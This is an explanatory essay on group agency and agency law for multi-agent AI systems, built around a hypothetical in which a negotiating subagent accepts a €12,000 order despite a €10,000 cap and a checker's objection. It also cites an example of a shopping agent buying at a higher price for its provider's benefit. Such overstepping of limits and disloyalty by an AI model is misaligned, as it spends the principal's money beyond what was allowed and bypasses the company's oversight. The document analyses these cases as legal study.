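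The point about missing counterparts applies less strongly to the purchase. The company that deployed the buying system set the system's limits and would receive the goods, so it is more like a board than the maker of a diagnostic tool is.

### The case against group agents

Some philosophers deny that groups are agents. Kirk Ludwig takes "we moved the piano" to mean that each of us, and nobody else, contributed to a single event, which doesn't require an extra agent that did the moving. Fourie (2026) explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that Manuel Velasquez allows groups only "as-if" intentions. People ascribe intentions to a company by analogy with a person, or because of a declaration, often a legal one, that they should treat it that way. That may be all a supplier needs, since a company can owe money under such a declaration whether or not it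 is really an agent.

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, answers List and Pettit's arguments for group agents. List and Pettit argue that treating a group as one agent gives simpler explanations. Spiegel compares this to describing a gas by its temperature and pressure, which is convenient but adds nothing to the particles. They also take the discursive dilemma to show that a group needs a mind of its own. She thinks it more natural to conclude that the members have failed to form a group view, and notes that they can relax the voting rule or assent to some result. Finally, they argue that we need group agents to assign blame. Spiegel's example is the privacy penalty of about $5 billion that a US regulator imposed on Facebook. She argues that the cost of such a penalty always falls on individuals, and may fall on employees who knew nothing about the matter.

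List's best reply is an argument he made before Spiegel wrote. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because they can't explain certain events without them. If social scientists likewise can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, that is a provisional reason to think they are agents. Spiegel would say that social scientists can explain it without doing so. Engineers can log every message inside an agent system, but this gives her only limited support, because the log of one purchase doesn't show how the system would treat the next quote. Working that out requires the system's decision rule and stored positions, which belong to the system as a whole. List therefore seems to have the stronger argument about explanation. Spiegel's point about penalties is stronger for agent systems than for firms, because subagents have no wages or savings, so any penalty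 has to reach people or companies outside the group.

### A test based on behaviour

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as one agent if treating it as a single, goal-directed agent correctly predicts what it does, including after someone changes its circumstances. The method has four steps.

A causal game is a diagram of a situation in which several agents make decisions. It has nodes for decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows from causes to effects. Each node has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value. A decision's mechanism is the agent's policy, which may change if the payoffs or the other agents' policies change.

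**Say what counts as rational.** A rationality relation lists, for each possible context, the policies that a rational agent with a given goal might adopt. The main one in the paper is best response. If U is the agent's payoff and c is the context, including everyone else's policies, then:

policy s is a best response in c ⇔ no other policy gives a higher expected U in c

A decision node is an agent with that goal if its policy is on the list in every context, including those that don't actually occur.

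In **causal abstraction**, the researcher looks for a simpler model that behaves the same way as the detailed one. The researcher groups the detailed variables into a few high-level ones and specifies how to translate outcomes and interventions (deliberate changes to the mechanisms) into the simple model. The simple model is valid if making a change in the detailed model and translating the result always gives the same prediction as translating the change and making it in the simple model. If a single agent in a valid simple model replaces several in the detailed one, those several form a collective agent.

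Jørgensen and colleagues exclude trivial agents by requiring an agent's behaviour to differ between at least two contexts. Without this requirement, anything would count as a perfect agent with a goal that makes all outcomes equally good, because any behaviour would be optimal. They also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if every component keeps the same policy however the rest of the game changes, and the translation loses no information about what the components respond to.

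Their main example is the actor-critic method in reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries only to predict the reward accurately. Neither part aims at the reward, but if the critic's predictions are the best possible, the actor's preferred action also has the highest expected reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with one reward-seeking agent is a valid abstraction of the pair. Similarly, a negotiator that aimed only to satisfy a checker, and a checker that tried only to predict the company's approval, could together act like one agent that sought the company's approval.

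Agents that share a goal don't necessarily form a collective agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 2 points if both choose 1, 1 point if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always take the 2 points, but two separate agents can get stuck both choosing 0, because neither gains by switching alone. Subagents with the same instructions can get stuck in this way too.

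### How far voting turns voters into one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also used their method to compare voting mechanisms. They simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries, each of which votes on how much to pollute. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and lose from the world total. The simple model treats each country *c* as one agent with preferences of the same form:

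U(c) = A·q − B·q² − D·Q²

Here q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and A, B and D are numbers that describe the country's preferences. The model's prediction depends on two ratios, A/B and D/B. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and trained a neural network to translate those changes into changes in A/B. They estimated D/B separately and assumed the changes did not affect it. They tested the model on 500 changes not used in training. The baseline always predicts the original pollution levels, whatever the change.

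| Voting mechanism | Average error, one agent per country | Average error, baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to report honestly, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit. Its score is expected, because the sum of the citizens' preferences has exactly the form used in the model. The small remaining error comes from training. The median vote is more informative because a good fit wasn't guaranteed.

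Under random dictator, each country draws one citizen at random and follows that person's preferences. The outcome depends on the draw, and treating the country as one agent gives worse predictions than ignoring the changes. A peer network in which any eligible agent may finish the task could have the same problem if the agents' judgements differ. An orchestrator that always decides is a permanent dictator, so its system should be more predictable, but mostly because the orchestrator itself is predictable.

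The citizens in this simulation follow formulas, and Jørgensen and colleagues only propose applying the method to language models. The countries also choose a single number, whereas the three reviewers had to answer linked questions. A group might well pass this test on price and still contradict itself about its reasons.

### Measuring synergy in teams of language models

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) did test language models, using a different measure. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the total has to match a hidden target. They can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to take different roles.

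Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona with an occupation and a personality. In the third, the agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might do.

The measure is synergy, which is information that several agents' choices carry together but none carries alone. For two agents, Riedl divides what their current guesses reveal about their next guesses into four parts:

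total information = unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + redundant + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either agent. A second measure tests whether the group's current error predicts its later error better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up.

Riedl found synergy in all three conditions, but the evidence came mostly from pooling many groups. On the second measure, about 3.5% of the groups individually passed the usual 5% significance threshold, no more than expected by chance. The conditions differed most clearly in how well three agents' guesses jointly predicted the group's later error. The guesses did so reliably only when the agents had been told to think about one another. Even then, all three guesses together predicted the error barely better than the best pair did.

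The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often they found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Three other models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, gave broadly similar results. The small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to break out of the swings, and Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in endless loops about what the others would do.

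This is evidence that a prompt can change how a team coordinates, but it comes from one simple game and from models released in 2025 or earlier. Riedl notes that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated thought, since it can arise in simple systems such as models of contagion. *From AGI to ASI* leaves open how far a group of copies of one model can be more intelligent together than alone.

### Why coordination is not yet commitment

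Riedl's groups could have hit the target every time without being able to promise anything, because they had no way to tell an outsider what they would do. Pettit distinguishes reporting an intention from avowing or pledging it. People who only report an intention can later excuse themselves by saying that they misjudged their own mind or that they changed it. Someone who avows the intention gives up the first excuse, and someone who pledges it gives up both. A group with an authorised spokesperson can't claim that the spokesperson misread its mind, because the spokesperson's words settle what the group intends. The group can also pledge an intention if being believed is valuable enough to keep it from changing course.

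The behavioural test doesn't detect this ability. An agent that always gives the best response changes its policy when the payoffs change, but a promise is supposed to hold even when a better offer arrives. If a buying system accepted one supplier's offer and dropped the order an hour later because a cheaper supplier appeared, it would look like a coherent agent that minimises costs, but it would be useless as a partner. If its goals also included a good reputation, the same test might fit a system that keeps its word. But that would show only that keeping its word served the system's goals, not that it owed the supplier anything.

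Pettit says he means commitment in the game theorist's sense, in which a speaker stands to lose something if its words prove false, not in the sense of an obligation. A group could be good at making such commitments and still lack the money to pay for 500 units. The agents in the purchase could not yet make even these commitments, because they had no procedure for turning their conflicting views into one and no spokesperson they had agreed to follow.

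## Which agent's word can bind the whole system?

A company cannot speak or sign for itself, so judges have had to decide whose words count as the company's. They developed agency law, which uses the word "agent" differently from computing. A legal agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal, with the principal's consent and under the principal's control. In the purchase of 500 units at €24, the obvious principal is the company that deployed the buying system.

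The four AI agents could not be the principal as a group. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American law from 2006, limits principals and legal agents to individuals, organisations and other entities that can hold rights and owe obligations, as Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents*. An agent's word may therefore legally bind a person or company, or nobody, but it cannot bind the system itself. A subagent cannot hold rights or owe obligations either, so a court could treat it as a legal agent only by analogy.

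### What the company permitted

Actual authority is authority that the principal has in fact given, expressly or by implication. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, illustrate the implied sort with an office errand. At three in the afternoon a boss tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the post $75. The boss never mentioned a carrier or a price, but the assistant could reasonably believe that the boss would accept the choice, and so probably had authority to make it. (Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, is not the Riedl who ran the number-guessing groups.)

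A spending cap changes the result. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a similar errand in which the boss allows $100 and the assistant spends $150. If that exceeds the assistant's authority, the assistant has to pay the extra $50.

The company in the purchase had capped the price at €10,000 and reserved the right to sign, so the negotiator had no express authority to accept at €12,000. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, in *Agentic AI Part II*, suggests that settings and permission toggles could be evidence of express authority. A user who repeatedly lets an AI agent do a kind of task without stepping in might give it implied authority. If the company had watched the system place several €12,000 orders and never objected, the negotiator might have had implied authority to accept at that price despite the cap.

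The outcome is less clear if the orchestrator left the cap out of the negotiator's prompt. A human buyer told only to "get the best price" might reasonably believe that €12,000 was acceptable. But the test concerns what the principal indicated, and the company had stated the cap to the orchestrator. A court would have to decide whether the orchestrator's prompt counted as the company's own instruction. It would also have to determine what the negotiator "believed", which Kolt calls challenging and controversial for an AI agent.

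The law is wary of handoffs. A legal agent generally may not pass the job to someone else. Kolt gives the Restatement's two exceptions:

- The agent reasonably believes, from something the principal said or did, that the principal consents to a subagent.
- An emergency or other unforeseen event requires action to protect the principal, and the agent cannot reach the principal.

When a legal agent appoints a subagent, the agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. A company that installs an orchestrator built to create subagents has presumably consented to some subagents, but it is less certain that it consented to ones that write to suppliers. The orchestrator also can't take responsibility for the negotiator as a person would, because it has no money to pay with. Kolt also asks whether an AI subagent should report only to the AI agent that created it or to the human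 principal as well. In the purchase, the checker reported its objection to the orchestrator, and no person at the company heard of it.

### What the company showed the supplier

Suppliers rarely see the instructions a buyer gives its staff. The law protects them through apparent authority, which is the authority an outsider reasonably believes an agent has because of what the principal, here the buyer, said or did. The leading English case is *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964).

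A property developer named Kapoor and a partner had formed a company to buy and resell an estate. Its board could appoint a managing director but never did. Kapoor simply acted as one, and the other directors knew it. He hired a firm of architects, Freeman & Lockyer, and when they asked for their fees the company replied that he had had no authority to hire them. The Court of Appeal made the company pay. Lord Justice Diplock explained that apparent authority is a relationship between the principal and the outsider, which the principal creates by a representation. In outline, he set four conditions:

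- Someone represented to the outsider that the agent had authority to make this kind of contract.
- Whoever made the representation had actual authority to manage the company's business, either generally or in the area of the contract.
- The outsider relied on the representation in making the contract.
- Nothing in the company's constitution prevented it from making such a contract or from delegating the power to make it.

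A representation can be made through conduct. The other directors made theirs by letting Kapoor run the company. The Court of Appeal relied on similar conduct in a more recent case, which Mondaq reports in *Court of Appeal finds PSP liable for deceitful representations made by agent*. The agent wrote from the company's email address and signed as "Head of Global Markets". The directors received copies but neither objected nor clarified what he was allowed to do.

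The negotiator could easily end up in Kapoor's position. Suppose the company gives it an address at the company's domain, lets it close orders with this supplier for six months, and pays every invoice. A purchasing director receives copies of its messages but never reads them. If a court applied the doctrine to software, "We accept 500 units at €24" would probably bind the company, because the supplier never saw the cap. The result would differ if this were the negotiator's first message to the supplier, sent from an unfamiliar address, because the supplier would then have only the negotiator's own claim that it was buying for the company.

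The orchestrator never wrote to the supplier, and the company had not represented to the supplier that the orchestrator had any authority. The orchestrator also could not supply the missing representation by writing, "Our negotiator speaks for us," because Diplock's second condition requires the representation to come from someone with actual authority to manage the business. In a case in the Gibraltar Law Reports, a man who held no office in a company, and could not contract for it, had no authority to present someone else as its agent. An orchestrator would also lack that authority unless the company's managers had given it the power to introduce other agents.

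A supplier that relies on apparent authority does not also have to check whether the buyer followed its own procedures. This rule comes from *Royal British Bank v Turquand* (1856), in which a bank had lent money to a company on a bond that carried the company's seal. The company's constitution let the directors borrow only what the shareholders had approved by resolution, and the company later argued that the shareholders had passed no adequate resolution. The court held that the bank could assume they had.

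The checker's clearance is an internal step of the same kind. A supplier dealing with an apparently authorised buyer need not ask whether a compliance subagent approved the order, and the company could not get out of the contract by producing a log that shows the checker rejected it. The rule doesn't protect an outsider who knows that the step is missing, or who has seen something that should make them ask. It also doesn't create authority for someone the company never presented as having it.

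Courts still reach similar results through apparent authority. *High Court finds private equity fund bound by its agent*, published on Mondaq, describes a case in which the rules for the fund's managing company required two managers to sign jointly. One manager signed alone, as the fund's "manager", and the court held the fund to the documents.

### An agent that vouches for itself

The House of Lords considered the limits of apparent authority in *Armagas Ltd v Mundogas (The Ocean Frost)* (1986), a case about a fraud over a gas tanker. The court had to decide whether a manager could create authority by saying that he had it.

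In 1980 Mundogas, a company that traded gas and chartered ships, had an option to buy a tanker and hoped to resell it at a profit. The interested buyers would take the ship only if Mundogas hired it back for three years. Mundogas's chartering manager, Magelssen, had authority to agree to the sale but not to the hire, and he knew he could never get that authority. He conspired with a shipbroker, who told the buyers that Mundogas had given Magelssen special permission. Magelssen then signed a secret contract to hire the ship for 36 months at no less than $350,000 a month. Freight rates fell, the scheme collapsed in 1982, and Mundogas handed back the ship. The buyers' company, Armagas, sued.

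The trial judge accepted that Magelssen's job didn't give him apparent authority to make such a contract. But he held Mundogas to the deal because he thought the job did give Magelssen apparent authority to tell the buyers that Mundogas had approved it. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, and the Lords upheld the reversal. Lord Justice Robert Goff had pointed out that an agent doesn't bind the principal by saying "I have authority", so it would be absurd if he could do so by leaving the room, coming back and saying "I have authority now".

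Armagas needed a representation from Mundogas's responsible management, and there was none. Mundogas had approved two earlier deals in which Magelssen exceeded his usual powers, but the buyers did not know of them and so could not have relied on them. It was also irrelevant that the buyers would have had difficulty checking with Mundogas directly.

If the negotiator writes, "I am authorised to spend up to €50,000," that adds nothing to what the company has shown the supplier. Confirmation from a second subagent adds nothing either, just as the broker's assurance added nothing. Even if all four agents vouch for one another in consistent messages, the company may still have represented nothing to the supplier.

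In *Armagas*, Lord Keith also held that an agent's position can never give general apparent authority for a type of deal that the outsider knows is beyond the agent's powers. If the company's standard terms had told the supplier that orders above €10,000 need a director's signature, the supplier could no longer rely on the negotiator's six months of successful orders. It would need a reason to think the company had approved this particular order. Lord Keith thought such cases "must be very rare and unusual".

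### An agent that passes on an approval

Seven years later, the Court of Appeal found one in *First Energy (U.K.) Ltd v Hungarian International Bank Ltd* (1993). The senior manager of the bank's Manchester office was negotiating finance with First Energy. He had told the firm that he could not approve the finance himself, but he then sent a letter saying, in effect, that head office had approved it. Head office had not, but First Energy accepted the offer in the letter, and the bank refused to honour it.

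The bank lost. According to *Law Report* (Magrath, 1993), Lord Justice Steyn reasoned that someone with no apparent authority to make a deal may still have apparent authority to state facts about it, such as that the principal has approved it. A ruling for the bank would have defeated the parties' reasonable expectations and ignored how banks and their business customers negotiate, since customers expect to hear head office's decision from the local manager.

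This looks very like the trial judge's reasoning in *Armagas*, and lawyers doubted *First Energy* for years. But *The Apparent Authority of the Unauthorised Agent* (2014) reports that the Privy Council unequivocally affirmed it in *Kelly v Fraser* (2012), a Jamaican appeal. Lord Sumption's explanation there, which IndiaCorpLaw quotes, largely reconciles the cases. Agents can't acquire authority just by claiming it, but a company can organise its affairs so that junior people who could never approve a deal are the ones who tell outsiders about approvals. Watts, in *The Agency Law Decisions of Lord Sumption*, calls such a person a communicating agent. On this reading, First Energy won because the bank had given its manager the job of communicating head office's decisions, whereas Mundogas had done nothing comparable.

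A relationship manager is not always a channel for the bank's decisions. In a 2019 case against the Bank of Cyprus over a manager at Laiki Bank, the High Court found that the bank had presented the manager only as a relationship manager. The customer had dealt with the bank for years and knew its internal procedures. Sidley's *English High Court Confirms High Bar for Reliance on Apparent Authority* (2019) adds that someone who relies on a mere "conduit" can recover only reliance losses, meaning what they spent because they believed the message. In the purchase example, the supplier would recover the cost of its materials but not its profit on the order. This limit is hard to reconcile with *First Energy*, where the court found a contract.

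An orchestrator that relays "approved" is in the same position as the Manchester manager if the company has made it the channel for communicating approvals. Suppose the company tells its suppliers that orders above €10,000 become final when they receive a confirmation from a certain address, and the orchestrator controls that address. If the orchestrator misreads the checker's report and sends a confirmation, the company may well have to honour the order, although no person approved it and the orchestrator had no power to. This could also happen without a misreading, because software can mark a plan as approved on arrival, before any agent has reviewed it, as Anthropic's agent teams show, and an orchestrator might relay that approval to a supplier.

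If the orchestrator instead sends the supplier a one-off message saying "Our director has approved this," and the company has never used the orchestrator for such messages, the case is closer to *Armagas*. The wording could be identical in both situations, so the message alone would not be enough to distinguish them.

An agent's word has much less force inside the system than it does with outsiders. When the orchestrator tells the payment agent "approved", no outsider is relying on an appearance of authority, and neither agent is a person whose expectations the law protects. If nobody with authority approved the order, the payment agent has no permission to pay, however official the message looked. Whether a permission keeps its limits as it passes from agent to agent is a technical matter.

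### Approval after the fact

A company can also adopt a deal that nobody had authority to make. Lawyers call this ratification, and courts will probably ask about it when an AI agent exceeds its authority, according to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025). If a manager learns of the €12,000 acceptance, knows that it broke the cap, and tells the supplier to go ahead, the company has ratified it and owes the money as if it had agreed at the start. A manager who knows the facts and takes the goods into stock has probably ratified the order too, because conduct can be enough.

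Ratification requires knowledge of the important facts, and in an agent system those facts may never reach a person. If the payment agent automatically pays the supplier's invoice, the supplier might see the payment as approval. But the payment agent had no more authority to buy at €12,000 than the negotiator did, so its payment is better seen as a second unauthorised act. If the company's managers allow repeated automatic payments to continue, however, they show the supplier that the company honours such orders, which can create apparent authority for the next one.

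### Spokespersons who say what no member believes

Philosophers ask a similar question about when a group has really said something, whether or not a court would hold the group to it.

Kirk Ludwig denies that groups are agents, but he still needs to explain how a company can make an announcement. He does so through what he calls proxy agency, in which one person's act counts as something another person or a group does because the people concerned have given the first person a role with that effect. When a spokesperson announces a merger, the members contribute by having accepted her in the role, even if they first hear of the merger on the radio.

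Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher who studies what groups know and say, holds instead that the assertion belongs to the group and cannot be broken down into assertions by its members. Roughly, a group asserts something through a spokesperson if the spokesperson reasonably intends to convey it, has the authority to do so, and speaks by virtue of that authority. The members don't have to believe it, so a tobacco company can assert that its cigarettes are harmless even if everyone who works there, including the spokesperson, knows they are harmful.

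On both accounts, "We accept" could be the company's statement even though the checker disagreed, because what matters is who gave the negotiator its role. The other subagents never accepted it as their spokesperson, so it was not their proxy. It is a more plausible proxy for the company, since people there put it in contact with suppliers, if a language model can have the intention that Lackey requires. But they gave it the role of negotiating and kept the power to sign for themselves, so on the philosophers' accounts the company probably did not accept the offer. A court might still hold the company to it because of the supplier's reasonable belief, since apparent authority is more a rule about who bears the loss when an outsider reasonably misunderstands than an account of what a group says.

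### An agent or an instrument?

All of this assumes that a court would treat the negotiator somewhat as it treats a human representative. Deborah DeMott, the reporter responsible for drafting the Restatement (Third), thinks that would be a mistake. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews the article in which she makes this argument. DeMott regards agentic AI as an "instrumentality" that one party builds and another uses, and as the legal agent of neither. Legal agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. The agent owes loyalty to the principal, remains under the principal's control, and is liable for losses it causes, so it needs its own assets to cover them. Software, however complex, meets none of the conditions that depend on being a person.

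Desai and Riedl agree that software cannot consent to anything. *The Phantom Agent*, an article from Stanford Law School, takes a more permissive view, arguing that legal intent has always been partly a device for assigning responsibility and that courts infer or even invent intent when they need it. Courts could therefore treat AI systems as "non-personal agents" and attribute their conduct to human principals without deciding whether software has a mind.

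If DeMott is right, the rules on actual authority and subagents can guide the design of agent systems but do not literally apply to them. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and the law of subagents depends on one agent being answerable for another. Apparent authority and ratification are less affected because they rest mainly on what the principal did. The company gave the negotiator an email address and paid its invoices, whatever the negotiator is. DeMott herself thinks that apparent authority could provide "anchor points for liability" when someone presents a "non-person tool" to outsiders.

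Mik doubts that this is necessary or that it would always work. If the AI agent is a tool, its user is already liable for what they do with it, so no doctrine of authority is needed. Apparent authority also assumes that the outsider sees two parties, a principal and someone who acts for it. Mik argues that a customer who uses a shopping bot on Amazon's website just thinks of the bot as Amazon. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal likewise treated an airline's chatbot as part of its website. The assumption of two parties fits even less well when the software runs unseen in the background or the outsider is itself an AI agent.

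Mik's point seems right about shop websites, but the negotiator in the purchase is a harder case. It writes emails, may sign them with its own name, and may mention that it has to ask for approval, all of which suggest someone distinct from the company. If the supplier doesn't know about the cap, the company must honour the acceptance on either view, whether because the negotiator appeared to have authority or because the words were the company's own.

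Treating the orchestrator as an agent and treating it as an instrument could lead to different results for the relayed approval. *First Energy* depended on the difference between those who decide and those who report the decision, and a tool does not report decisions in that sense. If the orchestrator is only the company's instrument, "approved" is the company's own statement, and the supplier need not show that the company made the orchestrator a channel for its decisions. The instrument view may therefore bind deployers more often, even though it sounds less generous to AI. It would still matter whether a supplier who knew about the cap could reasonably take the message at face value.

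Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, is more confident than Mik that apparent authority covers chatbots. Businesses choose the bot, give it their branding and set its limits, while customers cannot tell which of its promises are authorised. The argument is weaker in Hinojosa's own example, where a customer of a small British firm reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to offer an 80% discount, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the owner cancelled. A customer who had to argue a chatbot into an offer could hardly have reasonably believed that the owner had authorised it. Hinojosa also says that boilerplate disclaimers should not protect businesses. That may be fair for small print nobody reads, but under *Armagas* a limit that the customer knows about does count.

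The law treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows, if the fact matters to the agent's duties. If AI agents were full legal agents, the company might therefore "know" everything they had processed or could have inferred, which few deployers would welcome. DeMott thinks this could simplify litigation. Mik urges caution, because the doctrine was made for knowledge in human brains and nobody can easily extract what a network's weights contain. That difficulty is smaller for a system like the one in the purchase, because the checker's objection was a message in a log that a court could read.

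### Who stands behind the agent

When a human representative exceeds their authority and the company isn't bound, the outsider can usually sue the representative. *Directors' Authority*, a case note from 1969, describes a plaintiff who sued a company on two documents that a man named Richards had signed for it. When the company denied his authority, the plaintiff sued Richards too, for wrongly implying that he had it. American law also makes a legal agent a party to the contract if the agent doesn't reveal the principal's identity, because the outsider could then judge only the agent's ability to pay, as Desai and Riedl explain. A supplier can't sue an AI subagent on either ground, so if the company isn't bound by the deal, the supplier may have nobody to sue.

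A principal made of AI agents would have the same defect on a larger scale. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan, who observes that for two thousand years non-human legal persons, from Roman corporations to Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. Rajagopalan concludes that giving AI agents legal personality is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that enforcement matters more than status.

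Kolt draws on agency law mostly to show where its usual remedies fail. Pay and penalties work on people who have interests of their own, but AI agents often do harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty. Monitoring is difficult when agents act faster than people can follow. He wants new technical and legal infrastructure to support inclusivity, visibility and liability, and he sees promise in "humble" agents, which ask the principal what it wants because they are uncertain. A humble negotiating agent would have checked with the company before writing to the supplier.

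Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. They rely heavily on APIs, the defined interfaces through which programs make requests of each other, because no AI agent can buy anything online unless the seller's system cooperates. Software agents, unlike human ones, can be built so that they have to tell an outsider how far their authority goes. If every order from the buying system carried the company's name and the €10,000 cap in a field that the supplier's system checks, the supplier could not reasonably have believed that an acceptance at €12,000 was authorized. This remedy fits the doctrine well because it changes what the outsider knows, but it doesn't cover an acceptance that a negotiating agent sends by ordinary email.

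They also want developers to train AI agents in loyalty, which the usual goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness do not cover. In an example from their 2025 paper, an AI agent finds an item for sale at $425 and $450 and buys it at the higher price because the company that provides the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach a duty to the buyer.

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues more broadly that the developers who design, build and market an AI agent have persistent, extensive and obscured, though incomplete, influence over what it does while it is supposedly acting for the user. Lee calls these developers shadow principals and argues that agency law has no adequate tools for them, though she would adapt the law rather than abandon it. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the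 Age of Agentic AI*, had already used the term for developers, platform providers and advertisers. *AI Agents are not ready* similarly objects that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape an AI agent's behaviour, so the arrangement does not fit the pair of principal and agent that the law presupposes.

Stanford Law School's article suggests that, at least for shopping services, the customer would be the principal and the firm that provides the AI agent would be the legal agent. This answers DeMott's objection, since the firm is a person in law, can consent, and has assets. It fits less well where a company assembles its own buying system from a rented model and open-source code, because no outside firm has agreed to act for it.

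In the purchase, the negotiator's developer, a shadow principal, may have trained it to be agreeable, or to finish tasks rather than leave them open, which might explain why it wrote "We accept" so readily. That could matter a great deal if the company later tries to recover its €12,000 from the developer, but it matters much less to the supplier, who had never heard of the developer and relied on nothing it said.

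## Which person or company is bound when no human reviewed the deal?

The law of authority developed for human representatives, and lawyers disagree about how well it fits software. A legislature can avoid that dispute by writing a rule for machines. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts texts on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which is not binding unless a state enacts it. It covers contracts that one or more computer systems make or carry out without needing a person to review each step. It applies both to systems that follow fixed rules and to systems that behave unpredictably, as language models do.

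### The €12,000 acceptance under the Model Law

Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it. The company therefore can't avoid the order just by showing that nobody there read "We accept 500 units at €24". It can still raise other objections, and in the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) gives the example of a contract that itself requires a human to act. The company had reserved the right to sign, but only in its instructions to its own system. If its framework agreement with the supplier had required a director's signature, article 5 would not have stopped a court from rejecting the acceptance.

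Article 7 determines whose act the acceptance was:

- If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, the procedure applies.
- Otherwise, the act belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
- An unexpected outcome is not enough, by itself, to change the answer.

The company and the supplier had not agreed on a procedure, so the act belongs to the system's user. UNCITRAL wants courts to look for the person with the strongest link to the act. They can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefits, the type of contract, and customs in the trade or between the parties. The company deployed the buying system, set its limits and would have received the goods. It might object that it used the system to negotiate, not to accept orders above €10,000. But the rule doesn't require users to know what their system is doing, and nobody else has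 a stronger link to the acceptance.

An AI agent can't be the user, because UNCITRAL regards automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. So the negotiator, the orchestrator and the group of agents can't be parties to the deal, and a court need not work out which of them wrote what.

Article 7 could also help a supplier that has never dealt with the company before, because it depends on whether the company was actually using the system, while apparent authority depends on what the company has shown the supplier. Attribution under article 7 makes "We accept" the company's statement. Whether the company then owes anything depends on ordinary contract law, including its rules on whether a mistake undoes the contract.

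Article 8 is an optional extra for states that want a special rule on unexpected actions. It stops the supplier from relying on the acceptance if both of these conditions hold:

- The company could not reasonably have expected the acceptance.
- The supplier knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

The first condition is arguable. A company that lets a language model write to suppliers, with no hard limit on what it can accept, should expect it to overstep occasionally, and this company had installed a checker to catch such deals. But UNCITRAL records a view from the drafting that an action is unexpected if the party would not have made the contract had it known of the action from the outset, and this company would not have made the contract. The second condition clearly fails, because the supplier had quoted €24 itself, had never seen the cap, and had no reason to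 think the acceptance was a surprise.

Small changes in the facts would alter the result:

| Facts | Whose acceptance is it? | Can the supplier rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier has never heard of the cap | The company's | Yes |
| An earlier email told the supplier about the cap | The company's | No, if the company could not reasonably have expected the negotiator to exceed it |
| The quote had a misplaced decimal point, and the negotiator accepted €240 a unit | The company's | Probably not |
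| The firms had agreed that an order counts as the company's only if it carries a director's code, and this one had none | Not the company's | No |

There is no clear record of any state enacting the Model Law. UNCITRAL's September 2025 overview of enactments has no column for it (UNCITRAL, 2025). Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a Commonwealth model law meant to help member states adopt the Model Law together with UNCITRAL's other recent texts. However, some suppliers may already be able to rely on a similar rule. More than 90 states have enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which attributes a message to the party that programmed the sending system or had it programmed. That wording is harder to apply when the buyer rents the system from another firm.

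### What the European draft terms add

Two firms don't have to wait for a legislature, since they can put their own rule in a contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, drafted clauses for this purpose in a joint project of UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that proposes legal reforms. The institute had not approved the draft of 28 May 2026. Its basic rule matches article 7: the party that uses a system bears the legal effects of what it does. The draft's main addition is a choice of exceptions for an "unexpected outcome", which the parties can define in one of three ways:

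- an action outside the parameters or purposes stated in the contract;
- an action that the parties could not reasonably have expected, given the system and its purpose;
- an action that departs from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract.

The choice of definition could reverse the result of the €12,000 order. If the contract doesn't mention the cap, the acceptance is not unexpected under the first definition. Under the third, it departs from the company's setting, so the company might not be bound even though the supplier couldn't have known about the cap. Article 8 would have protected the supplier there. A supplier would be unwise to agree to the third definition without seeing the buyer's settings.

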